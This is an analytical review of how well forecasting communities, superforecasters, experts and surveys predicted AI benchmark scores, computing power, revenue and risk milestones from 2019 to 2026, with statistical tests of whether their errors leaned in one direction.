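A community's Brier score can match the score expected from calibrated forecasts even if its forecasts are biased. On Dillon's 41 questions, the Metaculus community should have expected a score of 0.2032 if it was calibrated, and it scored 0.2027, even though its forecasts implied 6.5 more developments than occurred. This can happen because the score depends less on the outcomes when forecasts are closer to 50%. If the community had given each of the 41 developments a 43% chance, it would have scored 0.24 with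 the expected 17.5 developments and 0.22 with the 11 that occurred, so it would have scored better than expected despite overpredicting progress.

The review didn't test whether forecasters tended to expect too much progress or too little. Its questions also covered AI laws, export bans, company strategy and funding, where "yes" doesn't always mean more progress. In 2023, Metaculus thought too few questions had resolved since Dillon's analysis to tell whether his conclusions had changed.

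It did find more overconfidence. The Metaculus Prediction pushed forecasts away from the middle, a step known as extremising, because crowds are often too hesitant. This seems to have helped on the yes-or-no AI questions, but it didn't help on the numerical ones. Metaculus explained to a reader that the community had already been overconfident on the AI questions where it scored worst, so extremising made those forecasts worse.

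### Benchmarks one way, computing power the other

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines whether the community's forecasts were biased in one direction. Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament in 2019. It offered prize money and had 111 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years, of which 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Prieto took the Metaculus Prediction at the moment each question closed, often more than a year before the outcome, and calculated the percentile at which each outcome fell.

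The pooled forecasts passed the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, but the errors went in different directions in the four categories of question:

| Category | Typical question | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a standard AI test by a given date | Underprediction |
| Computing power | GPU performance per dollar; total power of the 500 fastest supercomputers | Overprediction |
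| Publications | Number of new preprints in a branch of machine learning | Overprediction |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slight overprediction, not significant |

Prieto calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average percentile position in each category. The interval for benchmarks didn't overlap with those for computing power and publications, and it overlapped with the one for economic indicators by only two percentage points. He also ran a regression with benchmarks as the reference category, and all three other categories had lower average positions, with p-values below 0.01.

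Three of the benchmark questions show what these underpredictions looked like:

| Question | Middle half of the forecast | Outcome | Percentile position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet, an image recognition test, January 2022 | 86.5% to 87.6% | 88.3% | 0.98 |
| Score on PASCAL-Context, a test of dividing images into labelled regions, February 2023 | 61.7% to 65.5% | 68.9% | 0.92 |
| Perplexity on One Billion Word, a language test where lower is better, January 2022 | 21.2 to 21.5 | 20.3 | 0.94 |

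The ImageNet result was only 1.4 percentage points from the forecast median of 86.9%, but it landed at an extreme percentile because the forecast was so narrow. On One Billion Word, a new record was set a few days before the question closed, and the forecast clustered tightly around it, as if the record would probably stand for another year. Percentile positions help detect directional bias, but they don't measure how far progress was ahead of the forecast, and some of the benchmark misses were small in practical terms.

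The forecasts that overpredicted were also overconfident. When the outcome fell below the forecast's median, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only a fifth of these outcomes would have fallen below the 10th percentile.

The tournament forecasts were modestly accurate overall. Prieto scored them by how much probability they put near the outcome, compared with a forecast that treats all values as equally likely. The score is logarithmic, so each extra point means twice as much probability. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70 points, or about 1.6 times as much probability as the baseline, while all the site's numerical questions averaged 2.17, or 4.5 times as much. Peter Mühlbacher, a researcher at Metaculus and co-author of its review, objected in the comments on *Takeaways from the Metaculus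 AI Progress Tournament* that this comparison was somewhat unfair, because most questions on the site close much nearer to their outcomes. Within the tournament, however, Prieto found no relation between the score and the time from a question's closing to its outcome.

### Is the split real?

Prieto suggests that the split may exist because AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the wider world lag behind, but he gives several reasons to doubt this explanation.

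Some of the questions had little to do with AI. The list of the 500 fastest supercomputers consists mostly of machines for numerical simulation, and some of the top ones had no GPUs. The number of preprints over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. If we care about what AI systems can do, overpredicting these quantities hardly offsets underpredicting benchmarks.

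The largest errors on computing power also seem to have had a common cause. Prieto attributes them to high GPU prices, which he thinks came from supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. A shortage like this affects every question about performance per dollar, so several overpredictions are little more evidence of bias than one. There's no reason to expect the same error once prices return to normal.

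Mühlbacher asked whether the split was a statistical artefact or a lasting bias, and how likely Prieto thought the community was to underpredict a comparable set of new benchmark questions. Prieto was about 80% confident that the community had underpredicted benchmarks so far, but he gave no figure for new questions. He wouldn't bet on AI progress slowing down, but he expected that forecasters had already learned to predict faster progress, as he had.

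Prieto's 80% is sensibly cautious given p-values below 0.01. The strongest argument against an artefact is that the four categories came from the tournament's design, so he didn't search through many possible groupings to find a striking one. But four categories form six pairs, and correcting for all six raises a p-value just below 0.01 to nearly 0.06. The tests also treat the questions as independent. The regression measures differences between categories, so a GPU shortage would increase the gap between benchmarks and computing power even if the benchmark forecasts were unbiased, though it wouldn't explain the gap between benchmarks and publications. Prieto notes that nobody else had thoroughly checked his results.

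Benchmark underprediction is also hard to reconcile with Dillon's yes-or-no questions, where the community expected too many developments. Dillon's questions typically ran for a few months and often needed someone to attempt a particular thing, while any lab can set a benchmark record. This would make delays common in Dillon's questions and unexpectedly high scores common on benchmarks. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for both results is too weak to require one.

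Prieto found no evidence of bias in an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI, on either yes-or-no or numerical questions. Metaculus ran the tournament on a separate subdomain in late 2019 and early 2020, with a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. By 2023, 34 questions had resolved (23 yes-or-no and 11 numerical), too few to compare categories. Some of these questions were probably also in Dillon's sample.

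The participants averaged 1.77 points on numerical questions, much better than those in the later tournament. On yes-or-no questions, they may even have been underconfident. Prieto's regression suggests that when they said 70%, about 85% would have been better, although the data are also compatible with perfect calibration. So the overconfidence on numerical questions may not extend to yes-or-no ones.

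### Scores after 2023

Most of the tournament questions came due before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so Prieto's analysis provides little evidence about forecasts made since then. Metaculus responded by opening a question about its own future bias, which asked for the average percentile position on later benchmark questions. An average above 0.5 would mean that the community was still underpredicting. This is a better test than reanalyzing the old data, because the direction is set in advance. Detecting a true average of 0.65 with 80% power would take about 29 independent benchmark questions, and detecting an average of 0.6 would take about 65.

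No one seems to have published the outcome or repeated Prieto's comparison of categories on newer questions, so we don't know whether the split has persisted. A new comparison would have to use the Community Prediction, because the Metaculus Prediction that Prieto scored no longer exists.

More recent work confirms that the community is generally accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.084 for the community, compared with 0.161 for the best language model in the study. The paper mainly examines whether forecasters have started to copy language models' errors, which would make the forecasters' own errors more correlated. The community's forecasts tended to move towards the models' predictions, but both may have been moving towards the truth. These results don't show whether the community expected too much AI progress or too little.

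The most relevant later evidence comes from a tournament in which Metaculus asked for forecasts of 30 global statistics, one, three and more years ahead from 2022. Two of them concerned computing power. The table compares the forecasts for 2025 with the outcomes, which come from an informal check that a forum user made with the help of two AI models:

| Measure | Public forecast | Forecast by selected top forecasters | Outcome |
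|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used in the largest AI training run (operations) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Speed of the fastest supercomputer (operations per second) | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The public forecast was more than seven times too low for AI training and about two and a half times too high for supercomputers. The selected forecasters, who came from the most accurate 2% on the site, erred in the same directions and missed the training figure by a factor of 17. These are medians, so we can't tell how surprised the forecasters should have been, and two questions can't establish a pattern. But the results support Prieto's doubt about supercomputers as a measure of AI progress. Averaging the two questions in a "computing power" category would hide a very large underprediction on AI training, the only one of the two that is about AI.

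## Did forecasters underestimate benchmark scores between 2021 and 2025?

People who believe that forecasters underestimate AI progress most often point to benchmark scores. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reported that forecasters underpredicted these scores. Two contests that began in 2021 and 2022 covered fewer benchmarks, but their forecast errors were much larger.

Three benchmarks matter most here:

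- MATH contains free-response problems from mathematics contests for strong high-school students.
- MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level.
- QuALITY contains multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long.

MATH and MMLU looked very hard when they appeared. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, the best model solved only about 7% of the MATH problems in January 2021, while computer science students scored between 40% and 90%. Accuracy rose so slowly with model size that the benchmark's creators expected substantial progress to require new algorithms. On MMLU, most models did little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored 44%.

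### Four benchmarks, one year ahead

In August 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had released MATH, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The contest covered four benchmarks, each with a prize pool of $5,000. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score any system would reach on each benchmark by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, and the other two were vision benchmarks. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether a system can recognise small images that have been altered to fool it, and Something Something v2 tests whether it can recognise actions in short videos.

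The first forecasts came due in June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Underprediction, far in the tail |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% | Underprediction, far in the tail |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Underprediction, within the plausible range |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Overprediction, within the plausible range |

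The forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any system would score above 20% on MATH. They expected a gain of about 6 points over the year, but the actual gain was 43. On MMLU they expected a gain of 13 points, and the actual gain was 24. The errors on the vision benchmarks were much smaller, and one was an overprediction. With three underpredictions and one overprediction, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.625, so the only evidence of bias in this round is the size of the two language misses.

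The MATH result also depended on the release date of one model. Google published Minerva, a language model that scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had published Minerva a day later, the forecast would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low.

This doesn't make the forecasters right. They had expected a score of just over 50% only by June 2025, and AI got there about three years early, whichever day Google chose. But the example shows that when scores move in jumps, the direction of one miss is weak evidence of bias. A forecaster who expects steady progress will look too bullish between jumps and far too cautious straight after one.

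On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication, almost exactly as it later did on MATH. A forecaster who knew this could reasonably have kept a low median for MATH while giving a few per cent probability to scores above 50%. The MATH miss is therefore at least as good an example of overconfidence as of bias.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may have made their forecasts narrower than they wanted. One participant thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU outcome fell outside his 90% interval because of this limit, but he was 90% sure that the MATH outcome would have been above his 95th percentile even without it.

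Another forecast suggests that the software wasn't the main problem. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. They could enter any distribution they liked. The 50.3% that Minerva reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast, so it must have been much further into the tail of their expectations for 2022.

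### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecast distributions for the best MATH and MMLU scores as of June 2023. The actual score on MATH was 69.6%, at his 41st percentile, so his median forecast was slightly too high. The score on MMLU was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile, so his median was too low. The two percentiles average about 54, close to the 50 expected of a calibrated forecaster, but two questions are too few to detect anything smaller than a gross error.

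The crowds had mixed results. Metaculus forecasts from the same day were slightly higher than Steinhardt's, and he judged them slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters had another month and could have read his published forecasts. Their distribution for MATH contained the outcome, but they again missed badly on MMLU, with a July median of 72.5%, nearly 14 points too low. The MMLU outcome was far outside their final distribution.

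The direction of Steinhardt's small miss on MATH depends on the contest's rules, which excluded systems that used a calculator or trained on certain data. The paper that reported the 69.6% record also described a method that added about 10 points but relied on disallowed data. If the rules had allowed that data, the outcome would have been around 80%, probably above his median.

The 86.4% MMLU score came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, but some people knew the result earlier. One person who took part in both the Hypermind contest and a larger tournament in 2022 withdrew from the MMLU questions after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. The remaining forecasters were predicting a number that a lab had probably already measured. Their lack of this information explains the error but doesn't justify a narrow distribution, since they could have allowed for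 the possibility that labs had better models than they had announced.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, overstates the evidence about experts when it cites Steinhardt's contests as showing that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The 2021 contest had no separate group of AI experts. Steinhardt did think that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters, but he based this on conversations and on his own surprise at how much progress those forecasters expected. A year later, after seeing experts' written forecasts, he concluded that the experts had done better than the generalists.

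### The tournament of 2022

The larger tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023). *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then superforecasters and experts debated in separate groups, and then the two kinds of group debated together. The tournament offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for good written arguments. Forecasters made their last changes on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

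By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* sums up the result as underestimated AI progress and overestimated climate technology, in both groups. These are the probabilities they gave to what AI achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
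| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were much worse. In the opening stage, around July 2022, they gave a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024, even though Minerva reached 50.3% in the same weeks. Many apparently hadn't heard of Minerva. They raised their forecasts considerably in the later stages, but the forecasts were still too low.

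The experts' forecasts may come from very few people. Hadshar reports that between five and nine AI specialists answered the tournament's two questions about the arrival of general AI. If about as many answered the benchmark questions, replacing one or two of them could have changed the experts' figures substantially.

### What a low probability on the outcome proves

None of these figures proves bias by itself, so we have to look at all the questions together. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY is barely a miss, since the outcome was only slightly above the middle of their distribution.

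Suppose we read each figure in the table as the chance of doing at least as well as AI did. If a calibrated forecaster gives *n* such figures and they are independent, the chance that they add up to *s* or less is

P = *s*ⁿ / *n*!  (for *s* up to 1)

The superforecasters' four figures add up to 0.389, so P is 0.389⁴/24, or about 0.001. Doubling this gives a two-sided p-value of 0.002. The experts' figures add up to 0.985, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.08. Taken at face value, the evidence of bias is strong for the superforecasters and weak for the experts.

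But the Olympiad question shouldn't count the same way as the others. The tournament asked what year AI would win gold, so the question resolved in 2025 only because AI won, which exposes it to the surprisingly-early bias. The benchmark questions avoid this bias because they asked for the score at a fixed date.

One way to include the Olympiad fairly is to also count the date questions that are still pending. The tournament also asked when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test and several other tests, and the superforecasters gave this a 5% chance before 2035. Their forecasts therefore imply at most about a 7% chance that either event would happen by 2025. Gold in 2025 was still a surprise, but a milder one than the 2.3% suggests. For the experts, the same calculation gives at most about 14%.

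The three benchmark questions aren't independent either, because better language models raise all three scores. The table shows how much this matters:

| Questions counted | Superforecasters, p-value | AI experts, p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All four, treated as independent | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| Three benchmarks, treated as independent | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Three benchmarks, treated as one surprise | 0.24 | 0.60 |

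The correct value lies somewhere between the last two rows, depending on how strongly the three scores are correlated. The experts' record on these benchmarks is compatible with no bias in both rows. The superforecasters' record hints at bias, but a calibrated forecaster could easily have produced it if the benchmarks amount to a single surprise.

How these four questions became the headline also matters. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster answered 38 independent questions and we picked the four with the largest underpredictions, we would expect the forecaster to have given those outcomes an average probability of 6.4%, which is lower than the superforecasters' 9.7%. This comparison exaggerates the selection problem because the Forecasting Research Institute grouped the four by subject, but the tournament did have other AI questions.

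Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes three questions with a 2024 date: the cost of the largest AI training run, the price of computing, and the efficiency of training image classifiers. The institute's summary mentions "other AI progress indicators" among the 38 resolved questions but gives scores only for the four above. Forecasters could easily have overpredicted on the efficiency question. One team pointed out that the public table tracking it was rarely updated, and another that nobody had submitted anything to it, so real progress might never have appeared there.

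We can check the forecasts of training cost only roughly. For the end of 2024, the superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares these with a $60 million estimate that the research group Epoch made in 2023, based on the cost of training GPT-4. By that estimate, a model that existed in 2023 had already cost well over the superforecasters' median for the following year, while the experts' median was about right or too low. The estimate isn't an official resolution, and it again concerns GPT-4, the model that had already beaten the Hypermind forecasts for MMLU.

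### Green hydrogen and carbon capture

For comparison, participants in the same tournament expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups' median forecasts for direct air capture, as described earlier, were more than thirty times too high.

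So these forecasters didn't underpredict technology in general. If they missed on AI because careful forecasters always expect too little change, it's unclear why they expected too much on the climate questions. But the Forecasting Research Institute presented the climate results as surprises too, so those two results are no better a test of bias than the four AI results.

In all six cases, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The experts' greater accuracy on AI may not mean that they understand their own field better. If people who work on a technology generally expect more of it, their forecasts will be more accurate whenever it does well. The AI and climate experts were mostly different people, so this is a pattern across professions and not within individuals. Over all 38 questions, the most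 and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, did better than the individual forecasters. The median of all participants' forecasts may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

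That explanation matters for AI because benchmark scores in these years were neither. The no-change rule would have kept the MATH forecast at 50% from 2022 onwards, which was worse than any group's final median. The rule's success must come from the other questions.

Trend extrapolation is harder to judge because the result depends on which trend is extended. In 2021, the MATH benchmark had hardly any trend to extend. For training costs, one team noted that an older trend implied a training run costing between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion in 2021, while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Another team observed that costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Extending the older trend would have produced forecasts that were far too high, while extending the recent one would have underpredicted the cost of GPT-4.

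### Misses in more than one contest

The misses recurred, which weighs against all these doubts. Planned Obsolescence makes this argument, noting that paid forecasters underpredicted MATH and MMLU in 2021, superforecasters underpredicted them again in 2022, and the AI researchers surveyed that summer failed to anticipate what ChatGPT would do within months. Bad software or an unlucky date could explain a miss in one contest, but several contests with different people, rules and prizes are less likely to miss in the same direction for unrelated reasons.

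Some of the 2022 forecasters also knew that earlier forecasts had been too low. At least one tournament participant cited Steinhardt's first results as a reason not to underestimate progress again, and several teams listed faster-than-predicted progress as an argument for earlier AI dates. If their forecasts were still too low after that, the error looks more like persistent bias than bad luck. This is the best argument in these records for a bias toward underprediction.

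But this evidence is weaker than the number of contests suggests, because all of them included questions on MATH and MMLU. GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4% decided the Hypermind question for June 2023 and also set a minimum for the record at the end of 2024. The Hypermind and tournament misses on MMLU are therefore largely the same failure to foresee GPT-4. Some people also took part in more than one contest.

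The number of forecasters adds little evidence, either, since the superforecasters' errors were probably correlated. Superforecasters in the tournament discussed their forecasts for months, and Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of their median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while among the AI experts it rose by 35%. Debate between the two groups did little to correct either, since neither materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion about threats to humanity (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

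Steinhardt and the Metaculus community had the same public information as the other forecasters and were roughly right about June 2023. The repeated underpredictions came mainly from the Hypermind forecasters and the superforecasters, who are generalists. Hadshar notes that superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and that there is little evidence of the same skill in technical fields such as AI. The record is therefore stronger evidence of bias among generalist forecasters than among people who follow AI closely.

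Even for the generalists, the misses don't suggest a reliable correction. We can divide the actual gain in each score by the gain that forecasters expected:

| Forecast | Expected gain | Actual gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, MATH, June 2022 | 5.8 points | 43.4 points | 7.5 |
| Hypermind, MMLU, June 2022 | 13 points | 24 points | 1.8 |
| Hypermind, MMLU, June 2023 (median in July 2022) | 4.5 points | 18.4 points | 4.1 |

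All three ratios are above 1, so doubling every expected gain would have brought each forecast closer to the actual score. But the right multiple varied by a factor of four, and applying the largest one to the next MMLU forecast would have produced a score above 100%.

Later forecasts may no longer need a correction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were close to the outcomes for most of the benchmarks it examined. Those benchmarks were newer and harder, which matters because forecast errors can shrink on older benchmarks simply because scores are near the maximum. Once the best MMLU score was 86.4%, a forecast of further progress could be at most 13.6 points too low, so smaller errors on MMLU would not show that forecasters had improved.

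## Were forecasts for 2025 and 2026 wrong in one direction?

The survey whose median forecasts came close to most benchmark scores ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, organised it with researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that it had 421 respondents, recruited largely through the organisers' social media and mailing list. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, decades earlier than the researchers surveyed in 2016. If even this group expected too little progress, most other groups probably did too.

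Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025. The last column divides the actual gain by the gain that the median respondent expected:

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain / expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real faults in Python software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
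| Cybench (tasks from professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a desktop computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code an AI starts with and 1 is that of an engineer's reference solution, so an AI can score above 1.)

Four of the five forecasts were too low, but that doesn't establish a bias (sign test, p = 0.375), and two of the four underpredictions were tiny. The average error on the four benchmarks scored in per cent was +6.6 points, with a standard error of 6.0, so the sizes of the misses don't establish a bias either. Actual gains were 0.8 to 1.7 times the expected gains, compared with 1.8 to 7.5 times for the Hypermind forecasts of MATH and MMLU.

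An outdated starting figure may explain part of the largest miss. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. Respondents forecast a rise of 27 points. If they had forecast the same rise from 45%, their answer would have been 72%, halving the error. Epoch AI also reviewed the reasons a few dozen respondents gave. Some hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and many thought labs would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny.

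When Epoch corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, the forecast error doubled from 6.3 to 12.6 points. An update in July 2025 had changed most of the benchmark's tasks, so respondents had forecast scores on a somewhat different test. The RE-Bench outcome is also uncertain, because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher.

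On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents expected fast progress because labs optimise their models for this benchmark. But the 88% forecast was demanding. It required a single model to solve more problems than all the models Epoch had run on the benchmark had solved together (87%).

### The effect of one announcement

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but only because two groups missed in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

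Forecasts for the same benchmark and date therefore went from a large underprediction to a smaller overprediction within a few weeks. The combined median depended on how many people had answered before the announcement. On the survey's leaderboard, 138 of 413 people had done so, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (Lifland, 2026). With more early answers, Epoch would have found an underprediction.

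Respondents could also give 80% intervals. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the outcome, ranging from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The OSWorld share may predate the correction. Overall, the intervals were almost perfectly calibrated, unlike the overconfident forecasts on the numerical Metaculus questions that Dillon reviewed. But fewer than half of the respondents gave an interval, and there were only five outcomes to test the intervals against.

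### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

The rest of the survey was about dangers and effects on society. In four questions, respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the risk level of its models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking catastrophic risks. The median forecast was 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three rises happened. OpenAI removed the fourth area, persuasion, from the framework, so that question had no outcome.

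These probabilities add up to 1.55 expected rises. If the three were independent, the chance of all of them happening was 0.6 × 0.65 × 0.3, or about 12%. This is weak evidence of underprediction, and it depends on the weapons question. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare that question ambiguous because OpenAI had redefined the category, but the organisers later resolved it as a yes. Without it, two out of two rises happened, which had a 39% chance under the same assumption.

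The weapons question also shows how forecasters can miss an outcome despite being right about part of the technology. A model could reach the high level either by helping experts develop a novel threat or by meaningfully helping people with basic training create a threat. Many respondents argued that novel threats were unlikely. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that, but they also underestimated how much models would help people with basic training, and that help was enough to meet the definition.

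Revenue was the biggest surprise. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained it.

Here too, the organisers had supplied an outdated starting figure. Their total of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, whereas Epoch estimates that the total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, which removes about half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the error comes from underpredicting growth, because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

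Respondents overpredicted public concern. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. The median respondent expected 2% to name computers or advancing technology, but about 0.625% did. The forecast was 3.2 times the actual share, a larger relative miss than the one on revenue, though Epoch suspects that many respondents just picked a small round number.

The respondents' forecasts for 2025 were roughly right on benchmarks but far too low on revenue. This is an exception to the common claim that AI does surprisingly well on benchmarks and disappoints in practical use, which Prieto's analysis of the Metaculus tournament had pointed toward. One year of revenue at three companies is a single item, so it can't show that the claim is false in general. But the underestimate is striking because Epoch considers these respondents more bullish about near-term AI than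 almost anyone else.

### A forecaster's own review

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, also underestimated revenue. On 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement, she forecast $17 billion. She reviewed her answers a year later in Planned Obsolescence (2026). Applying the same multiple to the corrected starting figure would have given about $24 billion, which is still too low.

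On benchmarks, however, Cotra overpredicted progress on almost everything except FrontierMath, while the median respondent underpredicted it on four of the same five questions. The direction of error therefore depended on the forecaster, even when the questions were identical. Despite overpredicting benchmarks, Cotra finished ahead of more than 400 people.

In January 2026 Cotra made new forecasts, including one for the 50% time horizon that the research organisation METR measures. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The longest was then 4 hours 49 minutes, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March she thought this was clearly too low. But it may never be clear how accurate the forecast was, because METR needed new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately.

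Cotra also named ten tasks, giving five of them about an 80% chance of being possible for AI by the end of 2026 and five harder ones about 20%. Her probabilities imply five successes by then. In August she reviewed them in Planned Obsolescence:

| Status on 13 August 2026 | Tasks given 80% | Tasks given 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | Finish a Pokémon-like video game; solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | None |
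| Probable or disputed | Make a simple two-hour computer game | Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal |
| Unclear or close | Organise a child's birthday party; make a coherent four-minute video | None |
| Not achieved | None | Play a new strategy game like a top player; organise a wedding; make a festival-quality film; make an excellent ten-hour game |

She concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of successes doesn't support this. Two to four tasks had been achieved, depending on how the disputed ones are counted. Her probabilities implied about 3.7 successes by that date if each task was equally likely to be achieved in any month. Four successes would look early only if she had expected most of them late in the year.

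Cotra's impression comes mainly from mathematics, where AI systems had resolved more than a dozen open questions. The count doesn't reflect this because it records only that AI met a threshold, not by how much. The list may also favour AI. Cotra notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI systems.

### Grading a scenario by its pace

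In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development with numerical predictions for many dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with what happened in 2025 and estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

A pace of 1 means that events are happening on the scenario's schedule, and a pace of 0.5 means they are happening half as fast. In the scenario, the leading AI company's value rises to $500 billion by June 2025, two or three months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months. This fits the pace of 44% that Lifland later gave for valuation in the comments on the blog Second Thoughts.

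A pace can be turned into a date if we assume that it stays constant:

actual wait = wait in the scenario / pace

If progress runs at 0.65 of the scenario's pace, a development that the scenario places at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication, would take 2.7 years and arrive in late 2027. The logarithm of the pace equals the log error used earlier for dates. For a pace of 0.65 it is −0.43, which is an overprediction, but a much smaller one than in the 1957 chess forecast.

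The figure of 65% depends heavily on weighting. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped 15 predictions into categories and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66%, depending on whether they used means or medians. Without the grouping, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The ungrouped figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If all seven had been exactly on schedule, an overall mean of 75% would imply that the other eight averaged only 53%.

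Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figure because computing power is less informative than direct measures of what AI can do. That's reasonable, since a lab can buy the predicted number of chips and still get less capable models than expected. All these averages are below 1, so the weighting changes the size of the overprediction but not its direction.

Averaging also hides large differences within categories. Revenue and valuation together averaged 80%. If valuation was at 44%, revenue was at about 116%, which fits with OpenAI's annualised revenue reaching about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. By contrast, the scenario had the top SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

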